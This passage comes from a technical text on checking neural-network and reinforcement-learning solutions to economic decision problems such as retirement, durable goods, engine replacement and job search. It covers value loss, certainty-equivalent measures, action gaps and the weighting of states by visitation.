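A network that scores discrete options and picks the one with the highest score, as DQN does, can switch abruptly even though each score is continuous, but the boundary where it switches may be in the wrong place. In the second-to-last period of the retirement problem, the advantage of working shrinks by about 0.026 per unit of wealth near the boundary. An error of 0.01 in the estimated advantage therefore moves the boundary by about 0.4 units of wealth. People with wealth between the true and estimated boundaries make the wrong choice about work but can still consume the amount that suits that choice.

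Scoring every action becomes impractical when an action consists of several amounts. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, dividing each of d amounts into K levels gives Kᵈ actions to compare. With five amounts and ten levels each, there are 100,000 actions. A network that outputs the amounts directly avoids this comparison, but it again blurs the jump into a ramp.

When a policy randomises between discrete options, its probabilities change gradually across the decision boundary. Close to the boundary, it might retire a worker with 50 per cent probability, but each draw is either work or retirement. The auditor should compare individual draws, or the most probable action, with the reference, because averaging the draws would give an intermediate action that the policy never chooses.

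Randomising over amounts usually gives no such protection. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), policies for continuous actions typically draw from a normal distribution. That distribution has a single peak, so it cannot make consumption of 15 and 25 both likely without also making 20 likely. Distributions with several peaks, such as those from diffusion models, can put most of their probability near two separate amounts.

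### Remedies and what they assume

If the jump happens at a known date, the simplest remedy is to train separate networks for the periods before and after it. *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice* (2026) considers this for a model with 46 periods of work and 35 of retirement, and also considers using one network per date. In both versions, no network has to change abruptly at retirement, but this depends on everyone retiring at the same age. When people choose their retirement date, the boundary depends on their wealth, and the researcher does not know in advance which states belong to which network.

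In *Deep Learning Solutions of Large Non-Convex Life-Cycle Models*, Druedahl, Huleux and Røpke (2026) give the policy network one continuous output for each discrete option the agent can choose. The network might output one level of consumption for working and another for retiring. A second network estimates future values, which the program uses to calculate the value of each option at its own consumption level. The program then picks the better option, or computes choice probabilities if the model has taste shocks. During training, the policy network learns consumption levels for all options, including those the current policy would reject. Otherwise a good option could look bad because the network had never learned how much to consume under it, and the policy might never select it.

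This requires fairly few options and accurate estimates of their values. It also removes only the jumps that come from today's discrete choice. In the first period of the retirement problem, only one of the 19 drops in consumption occurs where the worker retires. The other 18 occur where the worker keeps working but changes plans for retiring later. A continuous output for "work" still blurs those drops, unless uncertainty or taste shocks have already smoothed them.

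Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička use a network that outputs *continuation values*, the expected values of entering the next period with different amounts of savings, instead of consumption. In their early-retirement model, people live for ten periods of six years. They work for the first six periods, choose whether to work in the seventh and are retired for the last three. The network takes the recent history of economy-wide shocks as input. For each age and productivity level, it outputs the value at the lowest level of savings and a series of positive increments, which the program adds up. The resulting curve always rises with savings, whatever the network's weights, so the method is called *shape-preserving*. In another application they also force the learned function to be concave, but here the retirement option makes some continuation values locally convex, so they require only that the values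 rise.

An ordinary optimisation step, the endogenous grid method with an upper envelope, then computes consumption. The network therefore only has to learn a continuous function, and the optimisation step produces the jumps. For workers in the period before the retirement choice, computed consumption jumps. The jumps gradually fade at younger ages because uncertainty smooths the continuation values. In the seventh period, consumption is smooth among those who work and among those who retire, but average consumption can fall as savings rise because more people retire.

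The method needs a known model for the optimisation step, continuation values that rise with savings, and an upper envelope that the program can compute, which is easiest with a single asset. The early-retirement model includes taste shocks with a scale of 0.08, so the retirement decision in its solution is smoothed.

Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička report mean errors in the equilibrium conditions below 0.2 per cent across the paper. For the early-retirement model, they plot absolute errors in the continuation values, because these values cross zero, so percentage errors would be meaningless. The plotted errors measure how far the network's continuation values are from values computed using its own next-period predictions. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička do not compare the jumps with a separate reference solution, so small errors are evidence that the solution is self-consistent, but only indirect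 evidence that the jumps are in the right places.

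## Value loss and matching averages

A network that blurs a jump or puts it in the wrong place makes mistakes, which may reduce the payoff a little or a lot. The *value loss* of a learned policy is the payoff lost by following it instead of the reference. Auditors usually estimate it by simulation. They draw a large number of households, simulate each household's life once under each policy with the same random incomes and returns, and average the difference in discounted utility. Using the same random draws for both policies makes the estimate more precise, because the draws usually affect lifetime utility far more than the choice between two good policies does.

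### Turning utility into consumption or cash

A difference in utility has no natural unit. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 changes no decision, but it makes the value loss 1,000 times larger. Changing the unit of money can also rescale the loss. Economists often describe a strongly risk-averse person by the utility function −c⁻⁴/4, where c is consumption. Measuring c in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies every utility by a trillion. A percentage of total utility is no better, because adding a constant to every period's utility changes the percentage and usually leaves every decision the same.

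The *certainty-equivalent loss* avoids this problem. It is the percentage of consumption that a person following the reference would give up in every period, whatever happens, to avoid switching to the learned policy. In *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice*, which uses the utility function above, one network's total discounted utility was 0.0278 below the reference's. The published figures imply a total of about −2.57 for the reference, so the network's total was about −2.60. Cutting consumption by a share λ in every period multiplies total utility by (1 − λ)⁻⁴. Setting this factor equal to the ratio of the two totals, which is 1.0108 before rounding, gives λ = 0.27 per cent, or about $108 a year for somebody who spends $40,000 a year.

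With logarithmic utility the conversion is simpler, because the same cut adds log(1 − λ) to each period's utility. The compromise plan for a worker in the retirement problem lost 0.041 over two periods whose discount factors sum to 1.98. Dividing the loss by that sum gives about 0.021, or about 2 per cent of consumption.

A *transfer-equivalent loss* converts the same loss into a single payment at the start of life, often given as a percentage of the household's starting cash. The two percentages can differ greatly. If a household starts with $10,000 and its lifetime consumption has a present value of $1,000,000, 0.1 per cent of consumption is worth roughly $1,000, or 10 per cent of starting cash.

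### When a small percentage is easy to achieve

Even when a problem is already stated in costs, the percentage gap between two policies depends on how much of the total cost is unavoidable. In the six-state engine problem, replacing at mileage 3 costs 31.44 and replacing at mileage 4 costs 31.13, a gap of 1 per cent. If the garage also pays rent of 10 a month, both totals rise by 100 and the gap shrinks to 0.24 per cent, although the rent does not affect the decision.

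Rawat's simulation of a fleet with a monthly limit on replacements shows why this matters. The costs are a running cost proportional to total mileage and a fixed charge per replacement. Mileage rises by one level a month with no randomness, so the only difficulty is coordinating the engines. Rawat started every policy from the same set of states and averaged DQN's results over ten training runs. The table shows average discounted costs.

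| Engines | Optimal policy | DQN | Mileage cut-off | Never replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 111.8 | 187.5 |
| 3 | 165.1 | 165.1 | 167.7 | 281.4 |
| 4 | 220.4 | 220.4 | 223.8 | 375.6 |
| 5 | 276.7 | 276.9 | 281.1 | 471.3 |

Rawat reports that DQN came within 1 per cent of the optimum for all five fleet sizes, and its largest gap was 0.07 per cent. Coming within 1 per cent would be a weak standard here, because the cut-off, which needs no training, is only about 1.6 per cent worse than the optimum. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between a simple rule and the optimum the network closes. With five engines, DQN closed about 95 per cent of that gap.

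The optimal cost per engine also rises only from 54.8 to 55.3 as the fleet grows. This suggests that the replacement limit rarely matters much and that larger fleets mainly test whether DQN can solve the single-engine problem several times at once.

Averaging over training runs can also hide poor results from individual runs. The standard error rose from 0.02 with five engines to 1.86 with six, which implies that individual six-engine runs typically differed from their average by about 6. That average was only 2 below the cut-off's cost, so some of the ten networks probably did worse than the cut-off.

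### DeepV and the durable goods model

Druedahl and colleagues tested their network, which has separate outputs for each discrete option, on a harder problem. Households live for 20 periods, earn a random income and cannot borrow. Each period they divide their money between everyday consumption, savings and one or two durable goods. A durable loses 15 per cent of its value each period, and a household that wants a different amount must first sell what it has at a 10 per cent loss. A household with two durables has four options: keep both, change only the first, change only the second, or change both. The model includes taste shocks with a scale of 0.1.

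The algorithm, DeepV, trains this policy network alongside value networks, which estimate how much the rest of life is worth after this period's choices but before next period's income is known. Both kinds take age as an input, so DeepV trains all ages together instead of working backwards from the last one. It uses the model's utility function and transition rules, which makes it a neural solver and not a model-free algorithm. Each round of training has the following steps:

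1. Simulate the lives of 150 households under the current networks. Add random noise to the amounts and slightly enlarge the taste shocks, so that the households also try choices that the current policy would not make.
2. Store these lives in a buffer that holds the eight latest samples, and draw a training batch of 150 from it.
3. Compute a target value for each situation in the batch. To do this, go through 16 combinations of next period's income shocks, calculate what each option would be worth under each combination, and average. These calculations use older copies of the networks that change slowly, much as in DQN.
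4. Move three value networks, which started from different random weights, towards the targets. Later steps use the average of the three, which is less noisy.
5. Adjust the policy network so that its amounts give more utility now plus estimated value later. Do this for every option. (This step starts only after 50 rounds, when the value estimates have become usable.)

Every tenth round, the program also runs the current policy without exploration noise on a fixed set of 100,000 households. It saves the networks if the households' average lifetime utility is the highest so far, and it uses the best saved networks as the solution.

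Without the noise in step 1, DeepV improved much more slowly and never matched the reference. When there is no noise, the value networks learn only about situations that the current policy produces, so the policy network cannot reliably learn from them that a different choice would be better.

Backward induction produced the reference solution on a grid with 100 points for income and 150 or 200 for each of the other quantities. Computing it on a machine with 72 processor cores took less than 20 minutes with one durable and more than 13 hours with two. DeepV, running on one graphics processor, matched the reference after about 20 minutes with one durable and 90 minutes with two.

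By the end of training, DeepV was slightly better than the grid policy, though for most purposes the two were tied. Households following the grid policy would have paid about 4 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of their initial cash to switch to DeepV with one durable, and about 5 with two. Initial cash averages 1.00 and income in each later period is also roughly 1, so 5 basis points of initial cash is about 0.003 per cent of lifetime resources.

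The ranking was reversed for errors in the Euler equation, which averaged less than 1 per cent of consumption for both solutions but were slightly larger for the network. When Druedahl and colleagues added the equation to the training objective in the model with one durable, the network's errors fell below the grid's. These errors exclude households close to the borrowing limit, and a household can have a small error even if it buys a durable at the wrong time.

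### What a score above the reference means

No policy can have a higher expected payoff than the optimal one, so if the network's lead is real, the grid solution is suboptimal by at least 4 or 5 basis points. The lead does not show how close the network is to the optimum, because it is only the difference between the two policies' losses relative to that optimum. The lead would be 5 basis points if the grid lost 5 and the network lost nothing, but also if the grid lost 50 and the network lost 45.

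Part of the lead could also be luck. The program chose the best of many candidate networks using the same 100,000 households on which Druedahl and colleagues compared it with the grid. This favours a network that happens to suit those households, whereas there was only one grid solution to compare. With so many households the advantage is probably small, but so is the lead. Comparing the final network with the grid on new households would remove this advantage.

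Two other results make an imperfect grid a plausible explanation. Druedahl and colleagues also ran DeepV on a simpler savings model without durables, which the endogenous grid method solves very accurately in under a second. The basic version of DeepV scored slightly below this reference, but matched it when they used several value networks and added the Euler equation to training. Peng and Guo found that their network was closer to a known formula than a grid was.

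As a further check, Druedahl and colleagues trained new networks for another two hours to correct the solution one age at a time, starting from the last. This did not meaningfully improve the solution, which is some evidence that the original network is near the optimum, although the new networks were of the same kind and were trained on situations that the existing policy had produced.

### Profiles, moments and choices

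Economists usually solve these models to study populations, so they also check whether the two solutions produce similar populations. A *life-cycle profile* is the average of a quantity, such as consumption, at each age. *Moments* describe the quantity's distribution at one age: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided it is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Correlations measure how closely two quantities move together across households.

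Druedahl and colleagues found no visible differences in the profiles. Most of the moments and correlations were also nearly identical, but those for the first period matched less closely. The table shows a selection of them for the model with two durables.

| Statistic | First period, grid | First period, network | Tenth period, grid | Tenth period, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consumption | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
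| Mean of durable 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mean of durable 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Skewness of durable 2 | −1.12 | −1.74 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of consumption and durable 2 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the two durables | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Households start life with almost no durables, so most have to buy some in the first period. The means under the two policies differ by only 0.01, but the skewness of the second durable differs considerably, so the policies give some households different amounts of it. The moments do not show which policy is right.

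Matching averages are weak evidence of matching decisions. Both simulated populations receive the same incomes, and a household that spends too much early has to spend less later, so average lifetime consumption cannot differ much unless one policy leaves money unspent. Errors can also cancel across households. If, at a given age, a network makes half of all households consume 10 per cent too much and the other half 10 per cent too little, average consumption at that age is still correct. If such errors occurred in every period, the certainty-equivalent loss under logarithmic utility would be about 0.5 per cent.

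The variance would expose those errors, but even a full set of moments for consumption can miss others. Suppose a network swaps the optimal consumption levels of two households. Both households then consume the wrong amount, but the distribution of consumption does not change. The correlation between consumption and cash might reveal the swap, but only if it affects enough households.

Comparing the same household under both policies is a stricter test than comparing averages. Druedahl and colleagues found that households' cash under the two policies had a correlation above 0.99 in every period. A high correlation does not rule out a systematic error, since a network that left every household with 5 per cent less cash would still have a correlation of 1. They therefore also plotted the relative differences in cash, which were small on average.

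The share of households that chose the same option under both policies was very close to 1 at every age, partly because of taste shocks. When two options compete and the shocks have a scale of 0.1, misjudging the difference between their values by 0.01 changes at most 2.5 per cent of choices, because most close choices depend on the shock, which is the same under both policies. Without taste shocks, the same error would change the choice of every household whose options differ by less than 0.01, if the error favours the worse option. Agreement could be much lower in a population with many such households.

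### Similar revenue, different chances of missing a target

An average can also hide how often a policy fails to meet a requirement. Razumovskiy and Karenin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a seller with six units each of two identical products. The seller chooses one of 16 prices for each product in every period. Demand is random, falls with the price and grows as the deadline approaches. If total revenue after seven periods is below 12, the seller pays a penalty of four times the shortfall.

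They trained DQN, PPO and A2C, which adjusts the policy directly as PPO does but doesn't limit the size of each change. They trained each algorithm in ten independent runs of up to 2,000 simulated selling seasons. Their dynamic programming solution took about 20 minutes to compute, while the learning algorithms each took at most 22 seconds.

With the most training, A2C earned almost as much revenue on average as dynamic programming, but it met the revenue target 11 per cent less often. PPO also came fairly close on average but missed the target almost half the time. DQN earned clearly less and missed the target most of the time. A policy that often misses narrowly can still have a good average because the penalty depends on the size of the shortfall. For a shortfall of 0.25, the penalty is only 1. If the target stood for a loan repayment, the seller might care more about the number of misses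 than about the average, and would need to see both.

Their reference is also approximate, because it uses a demand curve estimated from simulated sales and rounds cumulative revenue to steps of 0.5. A2C slightly outperformed this reference in some training runs when the two products differed. As with the durable goods model, outperforming an approximate reference does not show that the network found the optimum.

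### The same average loss from very different errors

Suppose everyone in a population would consume the same constant amount under the reference, and utility is logarithmic. Policy A makes small mistakes everywhere, and each person loses 0.2 per cent of consumption. Policy B is perfect for 99 people in 100 but handles one rare situation badly, such as a long spell of unemployment, and the remaining person loses 18.1 per cent. The average loss in utility is the same, since 0.01 × log(1 − 0.181) equals log(1 − 0.002) up to rounding.

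| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent loss | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Fall in average consumption | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| Loss of the median person | 0.2% | 0% |
| Share of people worse off than under the reference | 100% | 1% |
| Loss of the worst-affected 1 per cent | 0.2% | 18.1% |

Greater risk aversion gives severe losses more weight but does not remove the problem. With the utility function −c⁻⁴/4, a loss of 13.7 per cent for one person in 100 has the same certainty equivalent as a loss of 0.2 per cent for everyone.

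Some researchers also report the share of simulated paths that end below the reference. In this example, that statistic makes B look far better than A because it doesn't account for the size of each loss. In the portfolio study, the network with a certainty-equivalent loss of 0.27 per cent ended below the reference on about four paths in five. Conversely, a policy that gains 1 on 60 per cent of paths and loses 3 on the other 40 per cent beats the reference most of the time but is worse by 0.6 on average.

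Reporting several percentiles of the loss makes severe errors easier to see, if the percentiles reach far enough into the tail. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička do this for errors in household consumption in one of their models. The mean error stays below 0.08 per cent, the 90th percentile below 0.17 per cent and the 99.9th below 0.4 per cent. For policy B, the 90th percentile of the loss would be zero and the 99.9th would be 18.1 per cent.

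## Comparing decisions state by state

To find where a network goes wrong, the auditor compares its action with the reference action in each state. Counting the differences is easy, but it gives a nearly harmless mistake the same weight as a serious one.

### Disagreement, action gaps and visits

*Policy disagreement* is the share of states in which the learned policy and the reference choose different actions. The auditor can also compute it as a share of visits, so that frequently visited states count for more. If two actions are both optimal in a state, the auditor should not count a difference between them as disagreement.

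The *action gap* is how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state, according to the reference solution's action values. In the engine problem, a policy that replaces the engine at mileage 3 has an action gap of 0.11 there. (Many papers use the term only for the gap between the best and second-best actions. With two actions the numbers are the same.) The network's own action values can't replace the reference's, because a wide gap between the network's estimates need not mean that one action is much worse than the other. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) describes changes to the Bellman update that widen the gaps in the learned values without changing the optimal policy.

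The *visitation distribution* describes how often a policy reaches each state. In a discounted problem, a visit after t periods gets weight γᵗ, and the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The distribution depends on the starting state and the policy, since the policy's choices determine where it goes next.

Disagreement between policies can, on its own, be a poor guide to their value, as a job-search simulation by Rawat shows. Jobs differ in wage and in how pleasant they are. The problem has 112 states: 56 kinds of offer that an unemployed worker can accept or reject, and 56 kinds of job that an employed worker can keep or quit. The learning methods have no access to the worker's payoffs, only to which of two simulated careers the worker prefers.

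| Method | States where it chooses optimally | Share of the optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| A network infers the payoffs, then dynamic programming finds the policy | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy without inferring payoffs | 57.1% | about 95% |
| A simple formula that treats all jobs as equally pleasant | 50.0% | 91% |

The formula matches the optimal decision in 50 per cent of states, about as often as a coin toss would. It performs much better than this suggests, partly because workers can only hold jobs that they have accepted, so a wrong decision about when to quit a job has no effect if the policy never accepts that job. The value percentages make performance look somewhat better than it is, since a worker who rejected every offer and lived on unemployment benefit would get 54 per cent of the optimal value. The formula still achieves about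 80 per cent of the possible improvement over that baseline. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because Rawat measured agreement in a single training run and averaged the values over 30.

### The loss identity

An exact formula connects gaps and visits to the value loss. For a problem stated in costs, it is

V^π(s₀) − V\*(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ over s of d(s) · g(s)

The left-hand side is the value lost by following the learned policy π from the starting state s₀. On the right, g(s) is the action gap of the action that π chooses in state s, and d(s) is the share of π's discounted visits to s. If π randomises, g(s) is the average gap of the actions it might draw. The value loss is therefore the average action gap over the states π visits, divided by one minus the discount factor.

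Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this result for any two policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, state the result in the form used here, with payoffs in place of costs.

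To see why it holds, suppose the learned policy makes the decisions for t months and the reference then takes over permanently. If the reference takes over immediately, the total cost is V\*(s₀). Postponing the handover by one decision adds exactly that decision's action gap, discounted by γᵗ, because the action gap assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. If the handover never happens, the learned policy makes every decision, and its total loss is the sum of these discounted gaps. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the weights γᵗ. In a problem with a last period, the auditor adds up the expected discounted gaps period by period instead.

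*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticises the action gap because it measures the value lost by departing from the optimal action "just once", not the difference in value between two policies. The criticism is correct for the gap alone, but the identity also accounts for the number of times the policy makes the mistake.

The identity also lets the auditor measure the loss by simulating only the learned policy, looking up each decision's action gap and adding up the discounted gaps, instead of simulating both policies and subtracting their payoffs. This attributes every part of the loss to a particular state, but it requires accurate reference values. If those values are wrong by up to ε, each gap can be wrong by up to 2γε, and the total by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99.

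### Four policies with one mistake each

In the engine problem, the action gaps for the wrong choice at mileage 0 to 5 are 6.00, 3.21, 1.22, 0.11, 0.89 and 1.89. They are smallest near the switching boundary, between mileage 3 and 4, and grow on either side of it.

The table compares four policies that are each wrong in one state and optimal in the other five, so each has a policy disagreement of one in six, or 17 per cent. It shows their costs when the garage starts with a new engine at mileage 0, where the optimal cost is 25.13. The "discounted visits" column adds up γᵗ over all visits to the state with the mistake, so it equals d(s)/(1 − γ).

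| Mistake | Action gap | Discounted visits | Extra cost | Extra cost, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces at mileage 1 | 3.21 | 9.00 | 28.87 | 115 |
| Replaces at mileage 3 | 0.11 | 2.69 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| Keeps at mileage 4 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 5.7 |
| Keeps at mileage 5 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake at mileage 1 has an action gap 28 times as large as the mistake at mileage 3, but it costs 95 times as much. A replacement leads back to mileage 1, so the policy that replaces there repeats its mistake every month, while the policy that replaces at mileage 3 makes its mistake only once every three months.

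The mistake at mileage 5 costs nothing because this policy replaces every engine at mileage 4. If the garage bought a used bus at mileage 5, however, the policy would keep its engine forever. The garage would pay 5 a month, for a discounted total of 50, which is 18.87 more than the optimal cost of 31.13. The identity gives the same difference, as a gap of about 1.89 multiplied by 10 discounted visits.

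Measuring costs from a new engine cannot reveal this last mistake, however precise the measurement. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) computes the values of policies for repeated games exactly and counts a policy as optimal only if its value is within 10⁻⁹ of the best. This test is strict enough to catch a policy that differs on a path with a small probability, but it would still pass one that differs only on a path with zero probability.

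### Accurate values and expensive choices

Checking the network's estimated values can miss repeated mistakes too. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Job Search IX*, a worker receives a benefit of 25 per period and draws wage offers between 10 and 60 in steps of 5. The discount factor is 0.99. Value iteration shows that the worker should reject offers up to 50 and accept 55 or 60. Rejecting an offer and continuing to search is worth 5,322.

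The lecture then trains a Q-learning table on the same problem and measures its error as the unweighted average absolute difference in value across the eleven wages. For the first printed table, this average is 33, or 0.6 per cent of the value of searching. However, in that table accepting has a higher estimated value than rejecting at wages of 20 and 35. At 35, the estimate of the worker's value is off by less than 1.

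The Q-learning version lets a worker who has accepted a job reconsider in the next period. A worker who accepted 35 for one period and then went back to searching would lose 18.2. A worker who follows the table accepts again every period, so the loss is 100 times as large, or 1,822. About 14 per cent of all offers are at this wage. For an unemployed worker who follows the table, searching is worth about 4,313, 19 per cent less than under the optimal policy. The lecture's algorithm uses a large, fixed step size, which keeps its estimates noisy, and a better-tuned run would probably make fewer such mistakes.

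### A slightly misplaced boundary

Many mistakes near a switching boundary lose little value. Suppose the state is a continuous quantity such as wealth, and the network switches actions at a distance d from the true boundary. The network is wrong only for people whose wealth lies between the two boundaries. If f is the share of visits per unit of wealth, the two policies disagree on a share f · d of visits.

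Suppose also that the action gap is zero at the true boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it, at rate k. The gaps of the affected people then range from 0 to kd and average kd/2. Multiplying by their share gives an average gap over all visits of

f · d · kd/2 = f · k · d²/2.

Disagreement grows with d, but loss grows with d². Halving the distance halves the disagreement and cuts the loss to a quarter.

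In the second-to-last period of the retirement problem, the boundary is at a wealth of 30.44, and the action gap grows by about 0.026 per unit of wealth. Suppose people's wealth is spread evenly between 20 and 40, and a network makes some of them work when they should retire, but they still consume the best amount for someone who works.

| Boundary too high by | People who make the wrong choice | Their average action gap | Loss averaged over everyone, % of consumption |
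|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.013 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.048 | 0.49 |

A network that gets the retirement decision wrong for one person in ten loses only about an eighth of a per cent of consumption. An auditor who measured only disagreement would think the network much worse than it is, but the loss alone might not reveal that a tenth of the population retires at the wrong time.

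The same argument explains why a policy can be good before its values are accurate. If the network misjudges the difference between two actions by ε, its boundary moves by ε/k and its loss is proportional to ε². *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) proves a more general bound for problems with two actions. If the share of visits with an action gap below t is at most proportional to t^ζ, then the loss is at most proportional to the largest action-value error raised to the power 1 + ζ. When the gap grows in proportion to distance from the boundary and visits are spread evenly around it, ζ = 1. When Farahmand ran value iteration on a chain of 500 states, each sweep reduced the error in the values by 5 per cent and the loss by about 9 per cent. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the loss also falls faster than the error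 in the values when policies are learned from a fixed set of data.

A small error in the estimated values cannot reverse the ranking of two actions whose true values are far apart. When the values are close, an error can reverse the ranking, but choosing the worse action then loses little. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that mistakes do real damage when the gap between the values is about as large as the error in the estimates.

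The extra factor of d in the loss depends on wealth being evenly spread, so that a small displacement d affects few people. If many people have exactly the same wealth, just beyond the true boundary, a small displacement can put all of them on the wrong side at once. Disagreement then jumps, and the loss equals their share times their gap, without the extra factor.

A similar result holds when the action is an amount. Policy disagreement is of little use there, because two policies will almost always differ at least slightly. There is also no gap between the best action and the rest because, as Wang and colleagues point out, when the payoff varies continuously with the action, actions close enough to the best one are almost as good. They instead look at how fast the payoff falls as the action moves away from the best one. The loss typically grows with the square of the distance. A retired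 person in the second-to-last period who consumes 1 per cent too much loses the equivalent of 0.005 per cent of consumption over the two periods. One who consumes 10 per cent too much loses 0.5 per cent, a hundred times as much.

### Where the squared loss fails

The squared loss depends on the action gap shrinking to zero as the state approaches the boundary. In three important cases, the gap either does not shrink to zero or leaves out part of the loss.

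A continuous network may output an amount between two good ones. The earlier investor with the flat $8 fee should buy nothing until 4 percentage points short of shares, then buy the full shortfall. Suppose network A switches abruptly but at the wrong point, while network B's purchases rise steadily from 0 to 4 points along a narrow ramp around 4. Near the bottom of B's ramp, the investor pays the whole $8 fee for a tiny purchase. B's action gap averages $2.67 over the ramp, however narrow the ramp is. The following average losses assume that one investor in ten falls in each one-point range.

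| Width of the affected range | Investors affected | A: switch in the wrong place | B: ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1% | 0.2 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 0.01 points | 0.1% | 0.002 cents | 0.27 cents |

A's loss falls by a factor of 100 from the first row to the second, and B's by a factor of 10. Both networks disagree with the reference for the same share of investors, but at the smaller width B's loss is more than 130 times A's. A ramp's loss shrinks only in proportion to its width.

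A payoff that jumps at a threshold is worse still. In the earlier benefit example, somebody who should earn exactly $1,000 loses almost all of the $100 benefit by earning 10 cents too much. If a network overshoots for a tenth of such people, the average loss is about $10, however small the overshoot. More accurate outputs help only if they put fewer people over the threshold. Wang and colleagues assume that the payoff varies continuously with the action, so their results do not cover this case.

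Prices that respond to the boundary cause a subtler problem. In the sovereign default model, a government that defaults slightly too often loses little from each wrong decision, because defaulting and repaying are almost equally good near the boundary. At fixed bond prices, its loss would grow with d². But lenders respond to the probability of default, which changes in proportion to d, so the cost of lower bond prices is also proportional to d. In the earlier example, one percentage point more default risk lowered the bond price by about 1 per cent, so the government would raise about 1 per cent less on every bond it sold.

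The effect can also favor the learned policy. A government that defaults slightly less often than the reference gets better bond prices, and this gain can outweigh the small loss from repaying when default would have been slightly better. This is possible because the reference is optimal only for a government that takes its bond prices as given. Adding up action gaps at the reference's prices misses both effects, so an auditor should recompute prices for the learned policy.

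### Which states to count

The identity requires weighting each state's gap by how often the learned policy visits that state. Auditors often weight by the reference policy's visits instead, because they already have simulations of it, or weight all states equally, because that needs no simulation. The next table applies each weighting to the four engine policies, starting from a new engine and dividing the average gap by 1 − γ.

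| Mistake | Equal weights | Reference's visits | Learned policy's visits (true extra cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces at mileage 1 | 5.35 | 8.39 | 28.87 |
| Replaces at mileage 3 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Keeps at mileage 4 | 1.48 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| Keeps at mileage 5 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate what a learned policy will cost in use, the auditor should weight each state by how often that policy visits it. Weighting by the reference policy's visits would understate the cost of the first mistake by more than two-thirds, because the reference policy passes through mileage 1 only once every four months, while the learned policy is stuck there.

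The reference's visits also give the right total if they are combined with the learned policy's action values. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) uses this version of the identity. For the policy that replaces at mileage 1, replacing costs 60 under its own values, and keeping the engine once before resuming the policy costs 48.97. The difference of 11.03, times the reference's 2.62 discounted visits, again gives 28.87. Combining the reference's visits with the reference's action values, as in the table, does not give the value loss of either policy.

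Weighting states by the reference policy's visits measures how often a person who behaves optimally would get different advice from the network. It also limits the share of lives in which the network ever disagrees with the reference. If both policies start in the same state and face the same random events, they follow the same path until they first disagree. If a person makes 20 decisions and the policies disagree on 0.1 per cent of the reference's visits, at most 2 per cent of lives contain any disagreement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) measures disagreement this way and converts it into a bound on the loss. The bound has to allow for the worst case after the first disagreement, because the reference's visits give no information about what the network does from then on.

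Checking the states the reference policy visits can also reveal mistakes that another mistake conceals. A policy that wrongly replaces the engine at mileage 1 never reaches mileage 4, so wrongly keeping the engine there adds nothing to its extra cost of 28.87 from a new engine. If someone corrects the first mistake, the second adds 1.42 to the cost. An auditor who checked only the states the learned policy visits would have missed the second mistake.

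Equal weights suit an auditor who does not know where the policy will start, or who wants to know whether it is right everywhere. The used bus at mileage 5 is an example. Equal weights also give a worst-case bound. At most, a policy makes all of its visits to a single state, so with six states the true loss is at most six times the equally weighted figure. For the policy that keeps at mileage 5, the equally weighted loss is 3.14 and the bound is 18.87, exactly what the policy loses when it starts there. The multiplier equals the number of states, so the bound becomes useless as that number grows. For Rawat's fleet of six buses, the multiplier would be 46,656.

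When states are continuous, the effect of weighting them equally depends on the grid the auditor chooses. A grid with equal steps of wealth gives high-wealth states more weight than a grid with equal percentage steps. Adding grid points around a switching boundary to locate it better raises the measured disagreement without changing either policy. A disagreement of 10 per cent therefore means little unless the auditor also reports which states it covers, or which policy's visits were used to weight them.

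## What the reference knows and what it assumes about later decisions

The reference action may not be right for the learned policy, although a state-by-state comparison treats it as right. The reference may use information that the learned policy does not have. Its action values also assume that every later decision will be optimal, but the learned policy makes those decisions and may not make them optimally.

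### When correcting one decision raises the cost

In the engine problem, suppose the policy that wrongly replaces the engine at mileage 1 also keeps it at mileage 4. The garage has a used bus at mileage 4. By the reference's action values, keeping that bus's engine is a mistake with an action gap of 0.89.

Suppose the garage follows the reference once and then goes back to the faulty policy. The new engine will be at mileage 1 next month, and the policy will replace it then and every month afterwards, at a total cost of 60. Replacing now therefore costs 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60. Keeping the old engine costs 4 and brings the bus to mileage 5, where the policy replaces the engine and the total is again 60, so keeping costs 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58. Keeping is now cheaper, which reverses the reference's advice, because it delays the monthly replacements by a month.

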